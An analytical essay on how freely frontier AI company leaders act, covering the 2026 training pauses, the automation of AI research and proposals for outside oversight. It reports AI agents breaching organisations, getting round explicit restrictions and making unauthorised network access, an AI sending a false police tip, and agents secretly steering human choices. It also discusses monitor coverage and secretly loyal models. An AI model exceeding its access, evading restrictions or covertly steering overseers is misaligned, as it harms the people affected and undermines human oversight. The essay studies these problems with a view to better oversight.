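Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of the riskier simulated tasks used to train its models. In the autumn it delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Amodei said no incident had caused the delay.

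Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns as evidence that companies could act on their own, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

| Company | What it paused | For how long | Resumed by early December 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
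| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Yes |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident of additional safeguards | Unclear |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended | Unclear |
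| Anthropic, August | Riskier training environments and external cybersecurity tests | Several weeks | Unclear |
| Anthropic, autumn | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No |
| Anthropic, autumn | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse | No |
| Meta, by September | Release of a Muse model | Unclear | Unclear |

### Investors, liability and lost time

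None of these decisions clearly shows leaders defying their investors. Anthropic had mentioned the pretraining delay in its October registration statement, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, so anyone who bought its shares in November could have known about it. Shareholders also benefit from one of the delay's aims, which was to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

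Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early on the day Amodei used his second essay to announce the delay. An index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which obliged some funds to buy it, so the rise does not prove that investors liked the delay. The chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside shareholder, had publicly welcomed "deliberate pacing" before the September pause.

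OpenAI may have paused because it feared liability. Its agents had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and a second break-in during the same kind of training could have looked reckless in court. But concern for safety would have led to the same decision, so the timing of the pauses doesn't show which motive OpenAI had. Anthropic's pretraining delay is better evidence of voluntary caution if, as Amodei says, no incident preceded it.

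OpenAI also had reasons unrelated to the law, though the evidence doesn't show what decided the matter. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that a shortage of computing power had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month service. Pausing a training run can free chips for customers, which offsets some of the loss from pausing. Staff were also worried, and The Business Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* reports that Altman raised a possible slowdown at a company-wide meeting in the week that Coxon's warning about AI spread widely.

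A rival's progress during the pauses gives a rough measure of whether they were long enough to matter. AI capabilities double about every four months, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems. At that pace, a rival that kept working would improve by about 8% during a two-week pause and 27% during a six-week one.

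Those figures overstate what Anthropic lost, because it continued smaller-scale research. But it also gave up some capacity to improve models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from that work to security, monitoring and related teams, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive.

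*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. But Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so customers had new models to buy while the next one was held back.

Anthropic has also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models during the first 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. In his example, self-improving AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears, so the rule would add 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would add 360 to 540 days.

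The longest delay came earlier in the year, when Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, Anthropic's leaders accepted a competitive loss for the sake of caution. A company can do that without falling behind its rivals only if it is already ahead of them.

Competition therefore limited these leaders' choices but still left them some. They could delay for weeks or months, but none has shown that they would give up their company's place at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes Anthropic's record as mixed. He says the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances in ways that outsiders cannot easily see.

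An agreement among developers would loosen this constraint. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman propose shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the plan relies on agreement among developers and does not explain who would check that they complied. Amodei wants legally binding rules instead. If a private agreement worked, leaders could slow down without being overtaken, but no public body would gain the power to overrule them. Leaders would be freer than they are now, though they might not use that freedom for safety.

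### Why automated research weakens staff

OpenAI's employees had leverage when they threatened to resign in 2023 because the company could not continue without them. If AI agents had been able to keep its research going, the board might have refused their demands. Automation also weakens staff who want to slow their leaders down, because a walkout does less harm to a company when software can do most of the work.

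Staff also restrain leaders because they see what the company is doing. A large project needs people to write the code, run the tests and prepare the release, and any of them may question an order or report it. If AI agents do these jobs, a chief executive has fewer people to convince and fewer potential witnesses. California's whistleblower protection doesn't help if no employee has seen the danger.

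Staff lose power at an uneven rate as automation advances. Suppose a project requires 100 days of human work, and agents can do any automated part almost instantly. Automating the first 10 days of work cuts the project to 90 days, making it about 11% faster. When only 10 days of human work remain, automating 5 of them doubles the speed. Pistillo and colleagues cite this effect, known as Amdahl's law, to explain why companies have a growing incentive to remove the last human steps.

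Until the company removes those steps, the people who perform them can hold up the entire project. Automation could therefore temporarily give a few dozen researchers as much power as several hundred had before, even as most of their colleagues lose influence. Leaders would have a strong reason to keep that small group loyal or replace it.

### What the companies' figures show

Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" for the gradual transfer of AI research to AI agents. They divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions about it. The companies' latest reports suggest that the first part is well advanced:

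- In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90% of the code it was adding to its systems.
- About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August.
- Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve.
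- In November OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

These figures measure activity better than they measure independence from staff. Claude may write nearly all the code while people supply the ideas that make it useful. Companies publish such figures voluntarily and choose their own measures. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. In an outside assessment published in November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. However, Pistillo and colleagues note that the published version omits most of the decisive evidence.

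People already review little of the work that AI agents do. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that agents produce between 50 million and 100 million transcripts a week on that platform, so people read at most one in a million. Random spot checks could still reveal a common problem but would be unlikely to catch a rare one.

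Automated research still needs people, however. Claude sessions at Anthropic spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, and Anthropic says Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of the research it has measured. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Amodei wrote in November that models could not yet build their successors without people, but might soon be able to.

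People also still decide the broad direction of research and whether to release a model, but these people are mostly chief executives, chief scientists and members of safety committees. Most employees can therefore lose their influence over a company even while humans make all its important decisions.

### Measuring who has authority

Pistillo and colleagues propose that a US government centre for AI standards develop common measures, which companies would report to officials or publish.

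| Question | Proposed measure |
| --- | --- |
| Does anyone catch problems? | Plant flaws in agents' work and count how many get past both monitors and people |
| How quickly do people respond? | Time each stage from an agent's action to a fix |
| How independently do agents work? | Rate each type of task from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and identify lines of research that AI leads throughout |
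| What can agents use without approval? | Record the computing power, training runs and tests available to them |
| Which decisions must people make? | List them, including large training runs, internal deployments and shutdowns |
| Do people exercise their own judgement? | Give them flawed proposals from agents and count how many they reject |
| Do the limits hold? | Report every case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people |

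Agents can keep acting while people decide what to do. In the September incident at OpenAI, a monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A surge of alarms could take far longer to clear. At 50 reviews a week, people would need 100 weeks to review 5,000 alarms.

In 86% of cases in a recent trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly supposed to favour. Planting flawed proposals would test whether human approval is more than a formality. American airport security already uses a similar method, projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays.

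These measures would show how much authority people have handed to AI, but not how authority is divided among the people. A company could let its chief executive make every important decision and still appear to have strong human control. To show whether automation makes leaders freer, the reports would also need to state how many people outside the leadership know about each decision and whether any of them can stop it. Apollo Research has already tested monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, so it also has a professional interest in more testing.

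### Leaders with loyal AI workers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers an extreme result of replacing staff, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a state. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to cooperate. AI systems that could do those jobs and obeyed one person would remove that restraint.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a developer replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits, but managers argue that these would reduce productivity. The chief executive could then order the system to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass this loyalty to its successor until governments and armies were using models loyal to him.

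A chief executive could also gain power by keeping the strongest models from everyone else. Such models might help him hack military systems, develop weapons or find weaknesses in the law. He could say he was restricting access for security, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that was his real motive, because security is a legitimate reason to limit access to a dangerous model.

Forethought's argument, published in April 2025, depends on AI systems far more capable than those that existed then. Secret loyalty to company leaders would matter most if important institutions had adopted such systems without detecting it. Forethought does not expect AI to be loyal to leaders by default, because governments and the public will press for systems that obey the law. Some companies' leaders also depend on outsiders for the computing power to run an AI workforce. Amazon or Google could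 cut off much of Anthropic's computing power, but only if they noticed something was wrong.

Competition also provides some protection. Forethought thinks the danger is significantly greater when one project is far ahead, since rivals with similar models could help to detect or resist an attempt to seize power. But competition also gives companies a reason to automate quickly and replace staff who might have refused to take part. A slowdown that reduced the pressure to automate would therefore be safer if it did not also leave a single developer in front. Altman wrote in September that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used powerful AI to impose its worldview.

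### Models that refuse orders

AI systems that do research could be trained to refuse some orders. Forethought recommends training them to refuse requests to evade security or insert secret loyalties. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic already asks the model not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. If such training worked reliably, a chief executive who gave an illegitimate order would face something like a strike by the whole research workforce, which, unlike human employees, would have no shares to lose by refusing.

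But leaders control how the models are trained. A chief executive must persuade or replace human objectors one at a time, but a company can retrain a model once and change how thousands of copies behave. It could also use a version without the safeguards. Forethought therefore recommends audits for secret loyalties and security measures that work even against senior executives. Without these measures, the models' refusals protect the public only as long as leaders choose to keep them.

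A model must also distinguish an illegitimate order from one it has merely learned to resist. It would provide little protection if it refused too rarely, but it might obstruct a lawful shutdown or a board decision if it refused too readily. OpenAI's agents have already got round explicit restrictions, so training alone cannot guarantee that models will respect the right limits. Governments may also treat such refusals as a security risk, as the appeals court allowed in Anthropic's case.

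### The three-group model without staff

In the earlier example, regulators wanted a development speed of 2, staff 5, the leaders 7 and investors 9. Suppose these preferences stay the same, but automation makes a walkout harmless, so staff can no longer join an override.

| Rule for overturning the leaders | Leaders' speed with staff | Leaders' speed without staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any two groups suffice | 5 | 7 |
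| Any two suffice, and joining costs each 1 point | 6 | 7 |
| All groups able to act must agree | 7 | 7 |
| Any one can stop a speed more than 4 points from its ideal | 6 | 6 |

Under the first rule, regulators lose staff as an ally. Together they had held the leaders to 5, and regulators cannot agree with investors on a replacement. The leaders therefore get exactly what they want, although neither investors nor regulators have become weaker.

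Investors could still take the staff's place as the regulators' ally. If a serious accident lowered the investors' preferred speed from 9 to 4, they and the regulators would overturn anything faster than 4. Until such an event, the leaders would be free to go at 7.

Rivals affect what the leaders choose rather than any group's power over them. Suppose the leaders would prefer a speed of 4 if nobody could overtake them, and choose 7 only because competitors are moving fast. If staff could no longer restrain them, the leaders would have more room to choose, but that would not let them slow down. An agreement with rivals might, even if the rules for overturning the leaders' decisions stayed the same.

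A regulator can still act alone once research is automated, as the last row shows, but only if it knows what the company is doing. Staff who could no longer force a change might still warn officials if leaders hid how fast the research was moving, provided enough of them still worked closely enough on it to know.

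## What this implies for outside oversight

Outside overseers need to plan for the possibility that investors and staff will not restrain a company's leaders. Shareholders cannot outvote the founder at SpaceX or Meta, and OpenAI's staff have used their full strength only once, when they helped bring back a chief executive. Either group may still help on a particular decision, but overseers also need a way to act when both support the leaders.

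### Consent and stop rights

A law or a company's charter can require an overseer's consent before other groups override the leaders, or it can give the overseer its own stop right. These two powers have opposite effects in the three-group example, where regulators want a speed of 2, staff 5, the leaders 7 and investors 9.

| Who must agree to override the leaders | Overseer's role | What the leaders get |
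| --- | --- | --- |
| Any two groups | None | 5 |
| Any two groups and the overseer | Wants a speed of 4 | 5 |
| Any two groups and the overseer | Wants a speed of 8 | 7 |
| All three groups | None | 7 |
| All three groups | Can stop anything above 6 | 6 |
| All three groups | Can stop anything above 8 | 7 |

Requiring the overseer's consent never slows the leaders down. An overseer that wants 4 would side with regulators and staff, so the result would stay at 5. One that wants 8 would refuse to replace 7, so the leaders would get what they want. An overseer that never met would protect the leaders just as well, because it would never consent to replacing 7.

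A stop right has the opposite effect. Where all three groups must agree to an override, an overseer that can stop anything faster than 6 makes the leaders slow from 7 to 6, even though the groups are still deadlocked. If the company wins the overseer over, so that it objects only to speeds above 8, the leaders return to 7, the same speed as with no overseer. Capture therefore makes a stop right useless, whereas a consent requirement held by a captured overseer protects the leaders.

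An overseer can also be too strict. If it stopped any speed above 1, all three groups would be worse off than at 2. The rules could let the three groups lift a stop when they all agree. They would then raise the speed to 2 and no further, because regulators would object to anything faster. This appeal would guard against an overseer more extreme than everyone else without restoring the leaders' freedom.

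Authority is worth little without information, because leaders who can hide their true speed from staff can hide it from an overseer too.

### Five questions for any overseer

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, define control over AI as the power of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it while that can still change the outcome. By this standard, most arrangements for overseeing AI companies supply only part of what control requires. Five questions show which part is missing:

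- Who appoints the overseer?
- What does it see?
- What can it stop?
- Who can dismiss it?
- Has anyone used the power?

The last question matters because overseers often hesitate to use their strongest powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them during the years it worried about the bank. It never used the most drastic ones, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore regard a stop right as only a claim until someone has used or tested it.

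Overseers can also lose a power by using it. Fried and Reiter argue, according to Fortune, that OpenAI's directors undermined their own mission by dismissing Altman in 2023, since he returned and many of the people most worried about safety left. Dismissing him was the only strong measure the directors had. With a smaller one, such as delaying a single release, they could have acted earlier and risked less.

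### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the non-profit foundation, can overrule Altman when he judges a model safe enough to release. Stokel-Walker reports that it can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model even when it meets the company's own safety thresholds.

OpenAI does not need approval from its Safety and Security Committee to release a model, so Altman's decision stands unless the committee intervenes. To do that, the committee has to learn about a problem in time to act. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the company's leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, so much of the committee's information comes from the people whose decisions it reviews.

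OpenAI has tried to make the committee more independent of the company. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the foundation also appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, as a director. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so he can hear the directors discuss a release but has no vote of his own to defend. But the foundation's board still decides who sits on the committee, and many of the foundation's directors also serve on the company's board.

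The committee is not publicly known to have halted a release against Altman's wishes. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by the company's own researchers. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's internal process can stop a model when its leaders are willing to listen, but it doesn't show what would happen if they were unwilling.

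### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. That access would make it harder for leaders to mislead evaluators about how fast their company was moving.

Amodei pointed to bank supervision as a model for his plan to give evaluators a desk at Anthropic and the right to publish. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the plan lacks three essential features of bank supervision. First, a bank cannot cut off its supervisor's pay after a disagreement. Second, the supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows in advance what comes next. Third, the supervisor can take action, such as freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

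An evaluator that cannot order a stop can still alert a body that can, such as OpenAI's committee or the European Commission. Whether this works depends on the evaluator's contract. The published version of METR's November assessment of Anthropic omitted most of the decisive evidence, so outsiders could not check its conclusion. A contract that let evaluators send an uncensored report directly to a regulator would constrain leaders more than one that let evaluators publish only what the company approved.

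Access also doesn't guarantee that evaluators will understand what they see. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Developers would also have to say in advance which checks must be complete before the next major step. The two figures would show whether checking was falling behind, but they wouldn't measure safety, because the length of a check doesn't determine its quality.

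### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The text fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and Trump called the approach "self-policing". Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out what each company agreed to provide:

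- technical controls that monitor its models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same;
- an independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Each company can choose its own auditor and influence what the auditor examines, because the accord neither creates a common auditor appointed by the government nor prescribes a method of testing. The accord also gives no outsider the power to stop anything a company does.

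The board committee is likely to be weakest at companies where the founder has the most power over the board. Musk and Zuckerberg have enough votes to replace directors, so they could remove committee members who blocked a release. At Anthropic, where the trust elects most of the directors, a committee could be more independent of the founders.

The government has also claimed more power than the accord gives it. In October Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and interacted improperly with government websites. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force then told companies that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional". Officials and companies may therefore disagree about which parts of a voluntary system are compulsory, and the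 accord cannot settle the disagreement.

### An industry regulator

Demis Hassabis proposed a stronger arrangement in July, when he was still Google DeepMind's chief executive. Developers would fund a standards body to test the most capable models, and independent technical experts would make up most of its board. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States.

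On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). It is reportedly called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices the American brokers that fund it.

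Although FINRA is a private body, federal law authorised it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve its rules. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l'IA* (2026) reports that an AI version would also need a law, partly because rivals that agree on common limits may break competition law. Without that law, the companies could run a testing service but would struggle to keep a developer that failed the tests off the market.

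Smaller developers fear that the largest companies will write rules to suit themselves. Taha reports in *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body* that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. A requirement that a company with thousands of employees can easily meet may shut out one with a few hundred. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, draws on the history of finance to argue that industry bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

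Amodei has proposed a federal agency instead, modelled on the one that regulates American aviation, with the legal power to block unsafe models. Law professors usually object that such an agency would be slow. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, tries to avoid this problem in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his proposal, the government would license several private overseers, and developers could choose to join one in return for protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models.

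Competition among overseers might produce better tests, and the legal protection would give companies a reason to join. But a developer that can choose its overseer can also leave a strict one for a lenient one, which gives it some power to dismiss its overseer. Ball includes safeguards against overseers competing to be lenient, but they would depend on a government willing to withdraw a lenient overseer's licence even if leading developers had chosen it.

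### Audits that the law requires

A company that is legally required to undergo audits cannot cancel them when they become inconvenient. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, including X and those owned by Meta.

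Under the European rules, a platform pays for its own audit, but the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor also cannot have sold the platform, in the previous 12 months, other services related to the matters being audited. If the auditor recommends changes, the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it will not. The auditor cannot block anything the platform does, but the European Commission can use the audit to open an investigation or impose a fine.

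Financial auditing shows how this can fail and how governments can repair it. Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars from the energy company Enron and approved its misleading accounts before both firms collapsed. In 2002 Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. AI auditors would need similar inspection, and agreement on what a competent audit should examine. Accountants can compare a company's books with its bank statements, but there is no equally settled test of whether an AI model is safe.

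### An outside board that can delay

Andrew Hall's proposal would let an outside board delay a model's release by 90 days. A company's leaders may be more willing to accept a temporary stop than a permanent one because it restricts them less. A delay also gives staff, investors and officials time to learn about a dispute and decide what to do.

The delay would still hurt the company, because a rival that kept working would improve by about 67% in 90 days if AI capabilities double about every four months. Leaders would therefore have a strong reason to address the board's concerns before it imposed a delay, and the board might rarely need to use its power. But leaders who were sure of their plan could wait out the 90 days and release the model unchanged.

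Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content, offers some evidence of how far outside oversight can constrain a company. Meta paid for the board through a separate trust, so executives cannot easily cut its budget after a ruling they dislike. Meta must obey the board's decisions on individual posts, and has often restored or removed posts because of them, but it can reject the board's advice on general policy. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for making the changes hastily but could not reverse them.

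Zuckerberg let outsiders make the final decision on many small matters but kept control of the large ones. Hall's board would have power over a company's most important products, so leaders are likely to resist it more. A voluntary board is also vulnerable if those leaders can rewrite its charter.

### Naming the people who decide

Rosenbacke and colleagues would begin with a record that a company can keep on its own. Before acting on each consequential decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. It would add the outcome afterwards. The public would see a summary naming the person responsible, while an independent supervisor would see the whole record and keep the objectors' names confidential.

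The supervisor would come later, under a contract between the developers and an independent body. Its staff would work inside each company, but a common fund would pay them. They could stop training runs above a set size, releases of models above a set level of capability, and the use of agents outside a closed test environment. These powers would take effect only once enough developers had joined, so that the first company to sign would not be penalised.

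The authors acknowledge that a contract is weakest when the stakes are highest, because a company facing an expensive halt to its work could withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere. They therefore expect lasting oversight to require a law. Three of the four authors also disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a professional interest in the records they recommend.

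Naming decision-makers would make leaders bear more of the loss from a bad decision, but only if being named had consequences. It would not by itself reduce what leaders can do. Altman, for example, is already widely known to have the final say within OpenAI's management on releases.

### Senior managers in British banks

Britain has tested this idea in banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Since March 2016 regulators have had to approve banks' most senior managers before they take up their posts. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank must keep a map showing how these fit together. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can punish the responsible manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

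Surveys suggest that the rules changed behaviour. In a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators in charge, about 95% of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on how individuals behaved. However, the firms were answering their own supervisor, and the review had no comparison group of similar banks without the rules.

Penalties have been rare. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, but he kept his job until 2021. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration that locked many customers out of their accounts. Parliament also made it a crime to cause a bank's failure through a reckless decision, but prosecutors had brought no case by 2025. That year the government proposed halving the administrative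 burden of the rules.

History provides stronger evidence that personal liability affects risk-taking. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. New state laws had begun to protect a wife's property from her husband's creditors, so bankers who married after the change had less to lose if their bank failed. Their banks borrowed more heavily, broke lending rules more often and lost more money in the depression that began in 1873.

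British-style fines would matter little to AI leaders whose shares are worth billions of dollars. The regulators' power over appointments would matter much more, because they could use it to remove founders whom shareholders cannot remove, such as Musk.

### The designs compared

| Design | Who appoints the overseer | What it sees | What it can stop | Who can dismiss it | Has anyone used the power? |
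| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's safety committee | The foundation's board | Largely what company leaders report | Any release | The foundation's board | No publicly known halt |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | What an employee sees | Nothing | The company, when the contract allows | They have no stop right |
| White House accord | The company | What its auditor and board committee obtain | Nothing, for the outside auditor | The company | The auditor has no stop right |
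| Industry standards body | Undecided, but with an independent majority | Models up to 30 days before release | Nothing at first, later entry to the US market | Depends on its charter or a law | Still in preparation in October 2026 |
| Legally required audit | The company, within legal limits | Records and systems the law covers | Nothing, though a regulator may act on the findings | The company, which must hire a replacement | Yes, for online platforms in the EU |
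| Hall's outside board | Depends on its charter | Depends on its charter | A release, for 90 days | Depends on its charter | Untried |
| Supervisor in *Who Can Say No?* | An independent body | What an employee sees, and full decision records | Large training runs, some releases and agents outside test environments | The independent body | Untried |
| British rules for senior managers | The state | Bank records and managers' responsibilities | A manager's appointment or career | The state | Yes, but rarely |

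None of the arrangements that AI companies have adopted combines independent appointment, direct access and a stop right. OpenAI's committee has a stop right but relies on the company's leaders for information, while embedded evaluators have direct access but no stop right. If OpenAI's evaluators reported directly to the committee, Altman would no longer control what it knew, and this change would be relatively easy to make.

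### How much freedom should leaders keep?

Leaders' freedom has had good effects. Amodei could refuse the Department of War's demands because no investor could order him to accept them. Anthropic held Mythos back for several months at some commercial loss. OpenAI paused training within days of the 20 September incident, whereas the European Commission took two years to fine X. An overseer that had to approve every decision might have slowed some of these responses.

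In all three cases, however, the leaders were refusing or delaying something. A right to stop training and releases would not have prevented this, because it does not let an overseer order a company to build or sell a model. Oversight can therefore limit leaders' freedom to train and release models without removing their freedom to refuse or delay.

One important exception is a model that would help people defend themselves, because delaying its release can be dangerous. If an overseer held back a model like Mythos for 30 days, attackers would have 30 more days to exploit software weaknesses that defenders had not found. The overseer could reduce this harm by giving a limited group of defenders early access.

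Relying on leaders' good judgement is risky because someone else may later hold the same power. Other developers accepted the military's terms when Anthropic refused, so the public's protection from AI surveillance depended on more than Amodei's principles. An essay in Tech Policy Press accepts that companies may lawfully restrict how customers use their products, but argues that people should hesitate to let private firms settle fundamental questions of privacy and national security. A law against mass surveillance would bind the government and every developer, and would still apply after a change of chief executive.

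### Capture, deadlock and misuse

Capture is the main danger for the arrangements that companies control. Under the accord, an auditor who wants to keep its contract has a reason to avoid offending the company. Embedded evaluators face the same pressure, and OpenAI's committee depends on directors who also have duties to the business. An industry standards body would rely on money from several developers, so no single company could cut off its funding, but all of them might prefer lenient tests.

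Public bodies can also come to depend on the companies they oversee. The American aviation regulator let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. An AI supervisor would have to recruit from a small pool of experts, many of whom have worked for a developer or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a waiting period before anyone moves between the supervisor and the company. That would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would make recruiting harder.

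When an oversight body deadlocks, the default decides the outcome. A release goes ahead if OpenAI's committee splits evenly or if Hall's board cannot agree to delay it. If a standards body's approval were compulsory, the default would be the opposite, and a divided board could keep a safe model off the market. British regulators can similarly leave a post empty by failing to approve a manager, though the law sets them deadlines. Audits and decision records avoid deadlock only because they don't block anything.

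It is safer for a company to wait for its overseer to agree before taking a step that nobody can undo, such as publishing a powerful model's weights. If the company is making a small update that it can withdraw, it makes more sense to proceed unless someone objects.

The risk that governments will misuse oversight became clearer in June 2026, when American officials restricted Fable 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos after Amazon raised concerns about Fable's safeguards. They imposed strict export controls, and Anthropic took both models offline. The officials may have been right about the danger, but a government that can act this quickly can also do so for a bad reason, and a company can suffer most of the harm before a court hears its case.

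Critics of Hassabis's plan told TechCentral that it might leave Washington in control and merely make that control easier to exercise. If American law had required safety approval in February, the Department of War might have pressed for Anthropic's to be withheld until the company dropped its restrictions on Claude. The power to bar senior managers would be even more tempting to use this way, because an official could threaten Amodei personally. Private boards and evaluators are less exposed, although a government could still pressure their members.

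Separating the overseer from the government's buyers would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. The law could also allow a stop only because of dangers from the model itself, so that officials could not use it to renegotiate a contract. Written reasons would help a court tell which of these motives was behind a stop. Audits and the accord need fewer of these protections because they don't give anyone the power to order a stop.

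A time limit would reduce the harm from an unjustified stop, but it would also let company leaders wait out a justified one. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop that only a separate independent body can extend, with a fast right of appeal. If the supervisor were part of the state, a court could decide whether to extend the stop. Officials could then act within hours, but they would need approval from outside the government's chain of command to keep a model off the market for months.
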